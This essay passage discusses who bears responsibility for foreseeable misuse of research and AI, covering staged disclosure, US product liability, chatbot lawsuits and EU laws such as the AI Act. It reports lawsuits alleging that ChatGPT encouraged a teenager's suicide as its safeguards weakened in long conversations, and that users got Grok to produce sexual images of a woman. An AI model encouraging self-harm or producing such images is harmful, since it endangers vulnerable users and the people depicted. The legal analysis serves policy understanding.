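Researchers no longer have to publish everything or nothing. They can announce a result and delay the code, release weaker versions first, or share the full work only with people they have checked. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere published a paper showing that AI-designed DNA for dangerous proteins can get past the checks meant to catch it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the researchers restricted access to the data and methods in tiers. A non-profit, IBBIS, decides who has a legitimate need for them. Microsoft's Eric Horvitz said in WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* that no scientific publication had managed hazardous information this way before.

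Anthropic and OpenAI went further with the cryptographic weaknesses they announced this month and withheld even the names of the algorithms. The custom from computer security fits that case fairly well because replacement algorithms exist, although installing them everywhere will take years.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes making such arrangements routine. Authors could show sensitive material to approved outsiders, or withhold it at first, publish their reasons, and release it later. This would let outsiders check a claim without giving everyone the dangerous ability. But the Partnership on AI warns that a company could present ordinary commercial secrecy as caution. It is also hard to know when restriction is worthwhile. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that AI systems that do research can speed up both attack and defence, and that no public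 test measures which they help more.

### Product liability in the United States

American law is stricter about foreseeable misuse than most conference rules are. The details vary by state, but many courts use a test from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998) that compares a product with a safer version of it. The product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

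A manufacturer has to allow for some uses it never intended. In 1968 General Motors argued that it did not have to design cars to be safe in a collision because collisions are not part of a car's intended use. A federal appeals court disagreed because collisions are foreseeable.

Under the *Restatement*, a company that can reasonably design a danger out of a product should normally do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. Russell's ranking of interfaces also puts safer design above documentation, which is near the bottom.

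Product liability mainly covers injuries and damaged property. A company that loses only money after thieves exploit a default initialization vector would usually have to sue for breach of contract or bring another kind of claim. Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, applies only to businesses that sell or distribute products.

The law treats publishing an idea differently from selling a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that faulty software might also be a product. A paper about a method for recognising mushrooms seems closer to the encyclopedia,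 while an app that tells people which mushrooms to eat seems closer to the charts.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

The mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued the chatbot company Character.AI, claiming that the design of its app was dangerous for children. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

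In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They said that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that its safeguards weakened in long conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed, among other things, his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. It pointed out that its terms forbid users to get around safeguards and forbid minors to use the service without a parent's consent. But forbidding a use doesn't make it unforeseeable, since a company that writes such a rule has probably thought of people breaking it.

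These cases concern harm to the user, but Ashley St. Clair's January 2026 lawsuit against xAI concerns deliberate misuse by others. She said that users had got the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of her, and her lawyers argued that Grok was not a reasonably safe product. American courts have often excused the maker of an ordinary product when a criminal deliberately misuses it. That excuse is weaker when the product itself makes the harmful image and its maker could have blocked the request.

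### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The definition doesn't distinguish mistakes from deliberate harm. The duties tied to it fall mainly on providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, lending or policing. A provider must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse and deal with them in this order:

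1. Remove or reduce them through design, as far as is technically feasible.
2. Add controls for the risks that remain.
3. Give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

Suppose a company sells face recognition to police in the EU. It can foresee that some investigators will treat a match as proof, as some in Britain did. If the company could feasibly put the false match rate on every result, a warning in the manual would not be enough. The Act also requires the company to design the system so that people can oversee it and are aware of their tendency to trust it too much.

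Providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have separate duties to document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them against attacks and reduce "systemic" risks, which can include deliberate misuse such as using a model for help with biological weapons. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs to this group.

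The Act exempts models and systems made solely for scientific research, and research on any system before it reaches the market. It also exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the Act's bans or have to meet its transparency rules, for example by labelling deepfakes. Providers of open-source general-purpose models can skip some of the documentation unless the model poses systemic risks.

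Responsibility can also move to the deployer. If a police force turned an ordinary photo-sorting program into a tool for identifying suspects, the police force would take on the provider's duties for a high-risk system. Under this rule, a toolmaker isn't responsible for every use a customer invents.

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them. The table includes two other EU laws that affect software.

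| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's bans, for example on building face databases by indiscriminately copying photos from the internet |
| 2 August 2025 | Its duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to fine providers of those models |
| 9 December 2026 | The new Product Liability Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing |
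| 11 December 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties, including secure defaults |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in products such as toys |

### Defective software and secure defaults

The Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if the maker refuses to hand over relevant evidence. Courts judging a product's safety must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's introduction says this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children.

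A maker also stays fully liable to the victim when a hacker helps cause the damage by exploiting a flaw that made the product defective. Most moral arguments about the problem of many hands would not support a rule this strict, but it gives the victim someone to sue.

The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and the loss of personal files, but not financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination on their own. Someone whose messages leak because of a repeated nonce, or whom police question because of a false match, would need to rely on other laws.

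The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to making the cryptographers' standard a legal requirement. Companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU will have to supply them with secure default settings, unless a business customer ordering a tailor-made product agrees otherwise. They must also take care when they include other people's components. A company that ships a product containing aes-js and relies on its fixed IV will be responsible for the result, even though the volunteer who wrote that default is not.

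Requiring secure defaults can conflict with other requirements. Ruohonen (2025), in *"By design" principles considered harmful*, argues that such principles often serve as slogans and contradict one another. A completely open system would have no access controls, so "open by design" and "secure by default" cannot both apply fully. In Finland, officials who followed "open by design" published location data that allegedly included sensitive details of critical infrastructure. Similarly, the Cyber Resilience Act requires companies to process as little data as possible, while another EU law gives customers access to the data their devices produce. That access is less valuable when there is little data.

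Ruohonen recommends that lawmakers weigh such principles against each other before adopting them, and write in exceptions where the principles need balancing. This is sensible advice, but it is not an argument against every secure default. Setting a face recognition threshold brings the principles into conflict, but making an IV compulsory does not.

### Who has to do what?

The table gives the main duties, including those that have not yet taken effect.

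| | Professional rules | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who publishes a method | Discuss foreseeable harms and release risky models with safeguards, if the conference requires it | Few duties specific to misuse, as long as the work remains research |
| Unpaid open-source author | ACM's code, for members | Usually exempt from the two EU software laws; some AI Act duties remain, for example for high-risk systems |
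| Company that provides a model | ACM's code for members on its staff; conference rules if it publishes there | Document the model, reduce systemic risks if it is among the most powerful, and pay for injuries that a defect causes |
| Deployer | ACM's code for members on its staff | For high-risk systems, follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep records |

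The law largely matches LeCun's division between research and products, placing few duties on people who publish papers and many on those who sell or deploy systems. A company that gives software away may still have these duties if it does so as part of its business. An exemption from these laws also doesn't protect someone from prosecution for helping criminals, as the cases against the Tornado Cash developers show.

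This division protects researchers who cannot know how others will use their work, and it puts the cost on companies that can test a product and insure themselves. It works well when a company builds a product on someone else's work, such as a hobbyist's encryption library, but badly for a free face-swapping program that people download and run themselves, because there may be no company to sue. The victim can still pursue whoever made the images, if anyone can identify that person.
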